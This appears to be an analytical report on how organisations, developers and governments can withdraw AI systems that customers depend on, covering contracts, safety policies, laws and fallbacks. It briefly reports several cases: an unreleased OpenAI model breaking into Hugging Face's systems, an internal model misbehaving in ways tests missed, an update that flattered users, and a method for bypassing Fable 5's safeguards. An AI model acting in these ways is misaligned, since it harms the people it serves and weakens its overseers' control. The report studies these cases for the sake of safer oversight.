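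Removing a model only from risky uses requires knowing where it is used, and the Pentagon had to order its contractors to find out and report how far they relied on Anthropic. If a model turns out to be faulty, an organisation without a list of where the model is used may have to choose between a total withdrawal, which disrupts harmless work, and a partial one that misses some risky uses.

The court also considered whether the military could keep a version of Claude it already trusted. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". A customer can go back to an old model for a while, but may not want to keep using it because the field changes monthly.

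Since March, contractors had had to decide whether to commit fully to another supplier or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly, and legal uncertainty made that decision harder. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) set aside a separate designation of Anthropic, finding the government's record "slim". Four weeks later, the appeals court upheld the other designation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), so a developer that loses a large customer this way has its own reasons to fight the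 removal.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Economists have measured a smaller removal more exactly. When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, programmers there lost it over a weekend while programmers elsewhere in Europe kept it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days.

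Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Searches for ways around the ban rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people quickly found ways to evade the ban, and that finding them disrupted their work.

A halving of output is a surprisingly large effect for a four-month-old product. The estimate comes from two days in the week before Easter, when holiday habits could differ between countries, and GitHub activity is an imperfect measure of useful work. Programmers could also still use Copilot, GitHub's own AI assistant.

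Kreitmeir and Raschky later found a more complicated result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which tracked the daily output of more than 36,000 users and the quality of their work. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly wrote more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Novices may have been spending time on poor suggestions, while experts knew which work they could safely give the tool. If so, withdrawing a tool may hurt most the skilled staff whom managers are most likely to consult.

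The evasion also matters for safety, because employees who get round a block with a private account are still using the model, but their employer can no longer see what it does. If output recovers quickly after a withdrawal, people may have adapted well to working without the tool, or they may still be using it.

### What outages reveal

Outages are too short for anyone to rebuild a workflow, so they mainly show immediate dependence. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined the stock market during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume fell significantly, and it fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when investors would most want help interpreting it. Prices also showed signs of less informed trading. Hospitals, however, cannot always delay a patient's care until the service returns, as investors can delay a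 trade.

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) studied failures across eight services from three providers. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. Their data are useful for planning a fallback but do not cover what customers did during the failures.

The most encouraging evidence comes from customer service. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. The tool raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. When the tool was down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. That improvement was greater for those who had used it longer.

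These customer service agents seem to have learned from the tool. They read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, so they saw hundreds of good replies and kept doing the job themselves. A company that lets software answer customers directly would have no such practised staff to fall back on.

### Whether people lose skill while the AI works

A colonoscopy study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 suggests the opposite. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how well 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres that had begun using it to highlight possible growths on the screen. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

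| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That would mean doctors finding an adenoma in about 60 fewer patients out of every 1,000. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding one were 31 percent lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

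The study was observational, and something besides the AI may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The last row of the table also suggests that something else changed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although such tools usually raise detection in trials. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

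The doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. The difference matters for withdrawal because attention could return within days of switching the AI off for good, while a lost skill might take months of practice to recover. The study cannot distinguish the two because the doctors kept using AI for other patients throughout, and nobody has followed such a group after a permanent removal. A hospital would be wise not to assume that its staff will perform as well without the AI as they did before it arrived, and could check by having them occasionally work without it.

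A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence, though from people who were still learning. Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey a chatbot to help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary version did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without a chatbot, but 17 percent worse on an exam all of them took without AI. Students with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help did far better on the practice problems than those without a chatbot, and about as well on the exam.

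The students with the ordinary chatbot often asked for answers, while the support agents saw suggestions they could learn from, which may explain much of the difference. The design of a tool therefore affects how well an organisation can work without it. New staff are the greater concern, because someone who has only worked with the AI has no earlier skill to recover.

### Rehiring at Klarna

Some organisations also lose the people who did the work before the tool. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. It had handled two thirds of service chats in its first month. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, as IBTimes UK's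 *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) describes.

Klarna kept its assistant for routine questions and recruited people so that customers could always reach a human agent. It could therefore rebuild its staff gradually while most of the work continued. A company that had to switch off its assistant overnight would not have that time. If it could hire and train 50 agents a month, replacing 700 would take 14 months.

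Customer service is also one of the easier jobs to refill. Ford, another example from IBTimes UK, recruited experienced engineers after relying on automated systems. Such engineers take more than a few weeks to train, and a company that needs them quickly may find that its competitors have let theirs go too.

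## What contracts, company policies and laws provide

Even if an organisation still has people who can do the work, it may owe money for an AI system it has stopped using. It may also lose the system before the organisation is ready, because the supplier or a government stopped it. Contracts settle much of this in advance.

### Suspension, notice and refunds

AI suppliers give themselves broad rights to stop serving a customer. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend service if a customer breaks its rules, the law forbids the service, providing it would become materially more expensive, or a vendor cuts Anthropic off. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let it suspend access if it decides, at its sole discretion, that this is necessary to prevent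 harm.

A supplier that finds a dangerous fault can therefore act at once, and its customers bear most of the loss. This makes caution cheaper for the supplier but gives it little financial reason to help customers prepare a fallback.

Customers have some protection against smaller changes. Under a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI has to notify a customer when an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, on 30 days' notice, but has no right under the clause to keep the earlier version. Few large organisations could find out in that time how much of their work a change affects. The clause also makes it more expensive for OpenAI to remove a risky feature, because customers can then leave.

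When a supplier retires a model for ordinary reasons, customers usually get more notice. Anthropic's deprecation policy has promised at least 60 days for publicly released models, and Amazon's Bedrock service, which resells models from several developers, has promised at least six months. Until the retirement date, a customer can often stay on an older version, which makes it easy to roll back if the newest one misbehaves. After that date, the customer can use the older version only if the supplier chooses to keep providing it. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it could store them without offering them to anyone.

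ConductAtlas notes that payments under Anthropic's terms are generally non-refundable. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* allow OpenAI to suspend or terminate a customer's prepaid credits along with the customer's access. A deployer that has paid in advance may therefore have to pay for a replacement before it knows whether it will get any money back.

### Minimum spending and uptime promises

Most of Anthropic's business customers pay for what they use and can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn's (2026) article on the company's filing to sell shares, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. For these customers, the contract is a small part of what makes switching hard. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, or about four months of revenue at its average rate for the first half of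 the year.

Anthropic is trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with a fixed minimum spend in return for lower prices. Suppose a hospital pays $50,000 a month for an AI model, of which $40,000 is a minimum it owes whether or not it uses the model. A replacement would cost $45,000 a month. Without the minimum, switching would save the hospital $5,000 a month. With it, the hospital would owe $85,000 a month after switching, which is $35,000 more than it pays now, or $350,000 more in total if ten months remain on the contract.

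The hospital owes the $40,000 minimum whether or not it keeps using the faulty model, so continued use is very cheap. Taking that into account is not a sunk-cost error. The incentive to keep the faulty model is much weaker if the hospital can spend its minimum on an older model from the same supplier. Such contracts therefore favour rollback over leaving the supplier, which is fine unless the older model has the same fault.

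Uptime promises can penalise the supplier instead. A promise of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Suppose a supplier earns $80 million a month under contracts that credit customers a quarter of the monthly fee if availability falls below 99 percent. Shutting the model down for a day would cost the supplier about $2.7 million in lost revenue and $20 million in credits. An eight-hour shutdown would trigger the same credits, so the promise most strongly discourages short, precautionary shutdowns.

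Uptime promises typically measure whether a service responds, so a model that gives harmful answers usually still counts as available. A supplier that shuts the model down can avoid the penalty for downtime by sending requests to an older model. It can also exclude safety shutdowns from the promise, which removes the penalty as a reason to hesitate but leaves customers without compensation.

### Computing power that developers have already ordered

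Developers have much larger commitments. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations in November 2026, mostly for computing (EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). About half of this is due before the end of 2030. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

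These payments are large even for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months, so it took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. It owes $70.7 billion over the year that began in October, or about $5.9 billion a month. If it withdrew a model that brought in half its third-quarter revenue, and all that business stopped, it would lose about $2.8 billion a month in revenue while its obligations stayed the same. If half of the affected business moved to an older Anthropic model, it would lose about $1.4 billion a month.

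A company that cannot meet these obligations may fail. Kahn reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". The need for revenue creates pressure against any decision that would interrupt sales, even if nobody involved is defending past spending.

Several things reduce the pressure. Anthropic could use idle capacity for research or to run another model. It can also leave some contracts early. Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, describes a deal to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 that either company can end on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. With that much financial slack, Anthropic could probably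 survive withdrawing a model for several weeks. The filing shows that Anthropic has a strong reason to keep selling, but gives no example of that reason overriding a safety decision.

### Safety policies and models already released

The leading AI developers publish frontier safety policies, which describe how they will handle catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. Most of these policies focus on what a developer must do before training or releasing a new model, and contain much less about withdrawing one that customers already use.

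Anthropic once made a clear promise about what it would do if it found that a model needed stronger safeguards than it could put in place immediately. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a less capable model for some subjects. If these were not enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the danger threshold until the safeguards were ready.

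Anthropic expected to need this rarely, and a footnote committed it to choosing, among equally safe interim measures, the one that changed customers' experience least. The promise covered only a few catastrophic risks, so it would not have applied to a model that flattered users or misjudged benefit claims.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July, has no clause on withdrawing a released model. It contains promises to delay development and deployment, but these depend on competitors' models and safety measures. One applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another applies if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. In other circumstances, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" but does not commit to it.

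In its amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had reached the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. That threshold also defines a highly capable model. But OpenAI is close behind or ahead on many tasks, so Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead, and the first promise is unlikely to bind it soon.

The main reason for the change was competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, according to The Next Web. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund write that the old policy also had the drawback of giving Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to adopt expensive safeguards or pause. An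 automatic duty to withdraw a model could likewise discourage a developer from recognising a fault.

Williams and Freund think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. However, they already doubted that it would pause, and the old policy let it lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company would not keep. Their argument is more convincing when applied to pausing development, which could make a company fall behind its competitors, than to withdrawing one model and selling its predecessor for a month.

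The new policy did add a regular review of whether running systems should continue, which such systems usually lack. Every three to six months Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its deployed models and explain whether the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and they also approve deployments in the first place. If Staw was right about responsibility, they are not the ideal people to reconsider those deployments. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only when it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

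OpenAI is also changing its policy. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* ruled out deploying a model with "High" capabilities until the company had sufficiently reduced the risks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after one unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the hosting site, and another, Astra, had possibly reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause was expensive, but it delayed a future model without removing anything customers already had.

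In 2026 OpenAI reported that it had suspended a model its own staff were using. The model, built to work alone for long periods, had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but during limited internal use it behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. This resembles the case that Shlegeris imagined, in which a company catches a valuable model misbehaving, but OpenAI had kept the model's use limited, so the company's research probably did not yet depend on the model.

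A few policies cover shutting down a running system. The 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* included a temporary full shutdown if letting a system run would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is probably more important, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Its safety chapter requires a company that finds a model's systemic risk unacceptable to take suitable measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Signing is voluntary, and each company is the first to judge what is acceptable. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with European and Californian law, and the framework covers the company's released models and some internal risks.

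Less is public about how developers would carry out a withdrawal. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to run exercises and write procedures for safety emergencies, including procedures for restricting access to deployed models. The governance section of the current policy no longer contains this promise. But since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents. Anthropic's published plan covers these responses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Outsiders cannot tell from such a plan whether the night team has ever practised switching off a model. SB 53 does not give the state power to order a withdrawal.

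### The order that switched off Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had already released. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and forced Anthropic to disable both models for every customer within hours (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

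The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic presumably could not identify them quickly enough to keep serving them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig later advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). As with the Pentagon's removal of Claude, a partial withdrawal depends on knowing who uses the model and for what.

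Anthropic obeyed but objected. It understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It examined a demonstration and found that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right. Anthropic thinks a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

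*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after disabling it. The company reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026, citing Forbes). This was more generous than its usual terms. Business customers had less reason to expect compensation, since standard uptime agreements typically do not cover government-ordered suspensions.

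The case is strong evidence that a developer can switch off its best models the same day, but weaker evidence that a government could do so once customers depended on them. The refund dates suggest that Fable 5 had been on sale for only about three days, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available as fallbacks. Anthropic also did not have to decide that its own product was unsafe, which is the step where escalation of commitment would matter.

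Neither Italy's action against ChatGPT nor this order relied on a law written for faulty AI. Most AI-specific laws are newer, and the powers they grant to stop a system are largely untested.

| Law or rule | Who can stop a system | Applies from | Known use against an AI model or system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law | National authorities | May 2018 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
| US export controls | US government | Long established | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
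| AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | August 2026 for enforcement | No public case |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer, deployer or national authority | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not yet possible |
| US federal rules on high-impact AI | The agency using it | April 2026 | No government-wide count |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or sort emergency patients. Under Article 20, a developer with reason to think that such a system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and must also tell deployers. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend use and inform the developer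 and the authorities.

At present, a hospital with a failing triage system can keep using it while waiting for a patch, so long as it obeys other laws. Under Article 26, it would have to stop once it had reason to suspect a risk of this kind. A deployer that failed to suspend use could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But because the duty depends on what the hospital has reason to believe, it could also give managers a motive not to investigate closely. The Act provides no money for the hospital's fallback.

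National authorities could order a developer or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system. The company would have at most 15 working days to comply, and if it did nothing, the authority could itself restrict or withdraw the system. That is quick compared with the years GM took to act on its faulty ignition switch, but slow for a fault that harms patients every day.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time both to prepare and to build their work around systems that they could not easily suspend.

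The Commission already has powers over general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Developers' main duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model. Under Article 93 it can then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold discussions in which the developer can offer commitments instead. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

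For a large developer, the maximum fine of 3 percent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. If European sales of the disputed model brought in a fifth of the company's revenue, the fine would equal about 55 days of those sales. A developer that cared only about money might therefore resist a withdrawal it expected to last longer. But developers also have to consider their reputation, lawsuits and relations with the regulator, so open refusal seems unlikely. Slow negotiation is more plausible, because the Act sets no single deadline for moving from a first concern to a withdrawal.

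### Exit plans and switching rules in Europe

Since 17 January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required European financial firms to plan for leaving the suppliers of digital services that support a critical or important function. Those services would include an AI model that a bank needs for approving payments. The bank must have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must identify alternatives and be able to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting its business.

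DORA comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a working fallback, because it obliges firms to prepare before anything goes wrong. It has two weaknesses for handling a misbehaving model. Firms decide, within the rules, which functions are critical, so a model that began as a convenience may become essential before anyone reclassifies it. DORA also requires contracts to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. This helps a bank that is leaving a bankrupt or expensive supplier, but a bank that discovers a dangerous fault needs to stop using the model before the transition ends. Its exit plan therefore has to include a way to work without the model during that period.

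As a last resort, supervisors can require firms to suspend their use of a supplier that the EU has designated as critical. The first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks can use their models through those clouds.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, makes it easier for customers of cloud services in general to switch suppliers. A customer has to give no more than two months' notice, and the supplier normally has to complete the move within another 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the supplier can take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for the switch itself.

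The Act's definition of switching charges excludes penalties for ending a contract early, so a minimum-spend deal can still make leaving expensive. The Act also entitles customers to take their own data but not the supplier's intellectual property. A company can export its files and perhaps its stored prompts, but not a model it has spent a year learning to work with. 90 days is too long to wait to withdraw a harmful system, although a deployer can stop sending requests to it at any time and complete the move later.

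### American federal agencies and the bills in Congress

A memorandum issued by the US Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI that does not comply with a set of minimum practices. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt them.

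An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, however, if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The second ground is easiest to meet for the systems an agency depends on most. For example, an agency that has dismissed the staff who processed claims by hand can truthfully argue that stopping the software would halt its work. The officer who grants the waiver also works for the agency that wants to keep the system.

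There seems to be no government-wide count of systems that agencies stopped because the systems missed the April 2026 deadline. Agencies publish inventories of their AI, but a system that disappears from one may have failed to meet the rules, lost its funding or been replaced by a newer product. An earlier version of the policy, with a deadline of December 2024, let agencies ask for an extension of up to a year, and several did. This suggests that agencies facing a deadline often prefer an extension to withdrawing a system, though some may have used the extra time to fix real shortcomings.

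Congress may give the government broader powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

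Approval before release would avoid the problem of workflow dependence, but it would help less with a fault that appears only after a year of use. Liability could matter more in that case, because it would make the developer pay for some of the harm to outsiders that it can now ignore. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and by then companies may depend much more on the models it would cover.

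## Measures that keep withdrawal possible

A law can require an organisation to stop using an AI system, but the organisation still has to find the people or software to take over the work. It also has to accept that the system has failed, which may be hard for whoever chose it. Organisations can prepare for both problems, although most of the evidence on how to do so comes from banks, laboratories and ordinary software.

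### Let someone else decide

If people escalate to justify their own choices, as Staw's experiment suggested, a manager who inherited an AI system should find it easier to withdraw than the manager who bought it. In their encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, Kelly and Milkman advise organisations to hand decisions about further investment to new people. Bank loans are a good test of this advice because a bank must regularly judge whether borrowers will repay, and its records contain the answers.

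*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years. After senior executives left, banks tended to set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans. Loan losses did not predict departures, so the banks were probably not just dismissing executives who had lent badly. But even without escalation, a new executive has a reason to recognise bad loans early, because the predecessor gets the blame and later results look better by comparison.

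Executives may also leave because of the state of the bank. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, avoided this problem by studying 79 changes of chief executive at Indian government-owned banks, where chiefs must retire at 60 however well the bank is doing. In a new chief's first quarter, provisions for bad loans rose by 8.5 percent relative to income. The extra provisions predicted later bad loans, so they were not just an accounting trick.

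However, lending also fell by 7 percent in the year of the change, and not because new chiefs cut off bad borrowers whom their predecessors had kept afloat. After adjusting for market movements, the banks' shares lost 1.7 percent around the time of the new chief's results. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the new chiefs did not yet understand their banks' risks and were protecting themselves. Someone newly put in charge of an AI system might withdraw it for the same reason, even if it was sound.

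A planned change of personnel can improve reporting before it happens. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina that tended to reassign borrowers to a different loan officer after three years. Officers rated each borrower's risk from 1 (lowest) to 5. At the end of the second year, when a change was unlikely, the ratings were a poor guide to risk. Borrowers rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a change was imminent, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The same pattern appeared where the officer ended up keeping the borrower, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve the ratings.

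A company could likewise announce that a new manager will take over responsibility for each AI system on a fixed date, which would give the outgoing manager a reason to report faults before the successor finds them. The handover would probably have to come in less than three years, since many AI systems do not last that long.

Scrutiny can also give people a reason to hide problems. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and new decision-makers both reduced escalation in commercial lending. But some lenders avoided the bank's intervention by not downgrading risky borrowers, and escalated their commitment to them. If a "red" rating sends an AI system to outside reviewers, the team that runs it may keep rating it "amber". It would help if the team did not set the rating. The Argentine bank also had a computer-generated rating, based on repayment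 history and financial statements, which showed no unusual change in the third year.

Most of this evidence concerns loans, but Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested advice from laboratory research in a working organisation. They found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones.

The main drawback of replacing the original manager is lost knowledge. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that high staff turnover made banks worse at producing information, which raised their risk and lowered their performance. An organisation can limit this loss by keeping the original manager as an adviser while someone else decides.

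A new decision-maker may still not act. Peter Rawlins inherited the London Stock Exchange's Taurus project and did not intervene for three years. A reviewer who reports to the executive who approved the purchase is not very independent. Committees are an uncertain remedy because, according to Kelly and Milkman, groups escalate less often than individuals but go further when they do.

### Set limits in advance

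Before an AI system goes into use, when nobody has a failure to excuse yet, its owner can write down the conditions for withdrawing it, such as an error rate, a sum of money or a number of failed repairs.

In a laboratory experiment, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of reducing escalation. Having participants set minimum targets in advance, on the understanding that missing them would lead to a change of policy, reduced their commitment to a failing choice. This result fits the laboratory task about marketing software, in which people escalated less when they had a standard to judge results by.

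*Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (Heath, 1995) found that people tended to stop once their spending went over a budget they had set, even when spending more would have paid off. They escalated mainly when they had no budget or could not easily track their costs. A spending limit can therefore end a good project. It may also do little to stop a faulty AI system that is cheap to run, especially if its main cost is the time staff spend correcting it, which few organisations record. A limit on the number of failed patches would be easier to track.

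Limits on error rates have to allow for chance. Suppose that a triage system misjudges 2 percent of patients when it works normally and 6 percent when it has degraded. The hospital checks 200 patients a week and suspends the system if it finds nine or more errors. This rule has an 85 percent chance of catching a degraded system in the first week. It also has a 2 percent chance each week of suspending a system that is working normally, or about one needless suspension a year. If each needless suspension costs $100,000, as in the earlier triage example, the rule costs roughly $100,000 a year.

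People can still reinterpret a limit when they reach it, without changing the limit itself. Suppose the hospital's managers review the errors and decide that a third were borderline cases that should not count. Each exclusion may look reasonable, but a degraded system then appears to have an error rate of 4 percent, and the chance that it trips the limit in a given week falls from 85 percent to 41 percent.

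An organisation can make it easier to withdraw a misbehaving AI system by having someone outside the team count its errors, using a definition fixed in advance. It can also suspend the system automatically when errors pass a set limit, so that managers have to argue for switching it back on. Neither measure helps if the limit doesn't cover the problem that occurs. When OpenAI tested an update that turned out to flatter users, for example, none of the tests measured flattery.

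### Keep a fallback that works

Deciding to stop using a system is much easier when something else can do its work, as the contrast between the British exam boards and Arkansas suggests. The fallback can be an earlier version, a second supplier or trained staff.

An earlier version of the system is usually the cheapest fallback and the fastest to restore. But it may have the same fault, and the supplier may retire it. It may also no longer work with the software around it, as Knight Capital discovered when it reversed its trading update. A deployer that relies on an earlier version should test it against its current tools and data every time they change, and find out how long the supplier will keep offering it.

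A second supplier gives some protection against a fault in one company's models, and against a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. But the contract alone is not enough if nobody has adapted the prompts, permissions and checks to the second supplier's model. Sending that model a small share of real work, perhaps one case in twenty, would keep these up to date. The deployer then has to pay for two sets of tests and train staff to watch for two sets of mistakes.

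Two suppliers may also share faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written independently, then ran each one on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases much more often than if their errors had been unrelated. The programmers apparently found the same parts of the problem difficult.

AI models may have even more in common, since developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated between the more accurate models, which are the ones a deployer would most likely choose. Before relying on a second model, a deployer can test it on the cases the first one got wrong,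 though this will not reveal a shared fault that nobody has noticed yet. Two models can also become unavailable together if they run in the same cloud company's data centres.

Staff are less likely to share a model's faults, but they can take over from it only if they still know how to do the work. The evidence that staff keep their skills is encouraging for customer-service agents but not for the Polish doctors. An organisation can have staff regularly practise working without the system. If 40 clerks each do so one day in ten, and are half as fast on those days, the office loses the output of two clerks. Managers may be tempted to cancel practice when the office is busy, and practice on easy cases may leave staff unprepared for hard ones. New clerks need more practice than experienced ones.

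### Rehearse the withdrawal

A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software code, accidentally deleted data from its live database. The company then found that none of its five backup and replication methods was working reliably. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier.

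Netflix switches off parts of its system to test whether the rest keeps working. In some exercises it moves all its traffic out of one of Amazon's server regions. When part of Amazon's service failed in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption and credited these exercises. This is Netflix's own account, and there is no comparison with a similar company that did not rehearse. Netflix could also switch to copies of the same software running elsewhere, whereas an organisation that withdraws a faulty AI system has to switch to something different.

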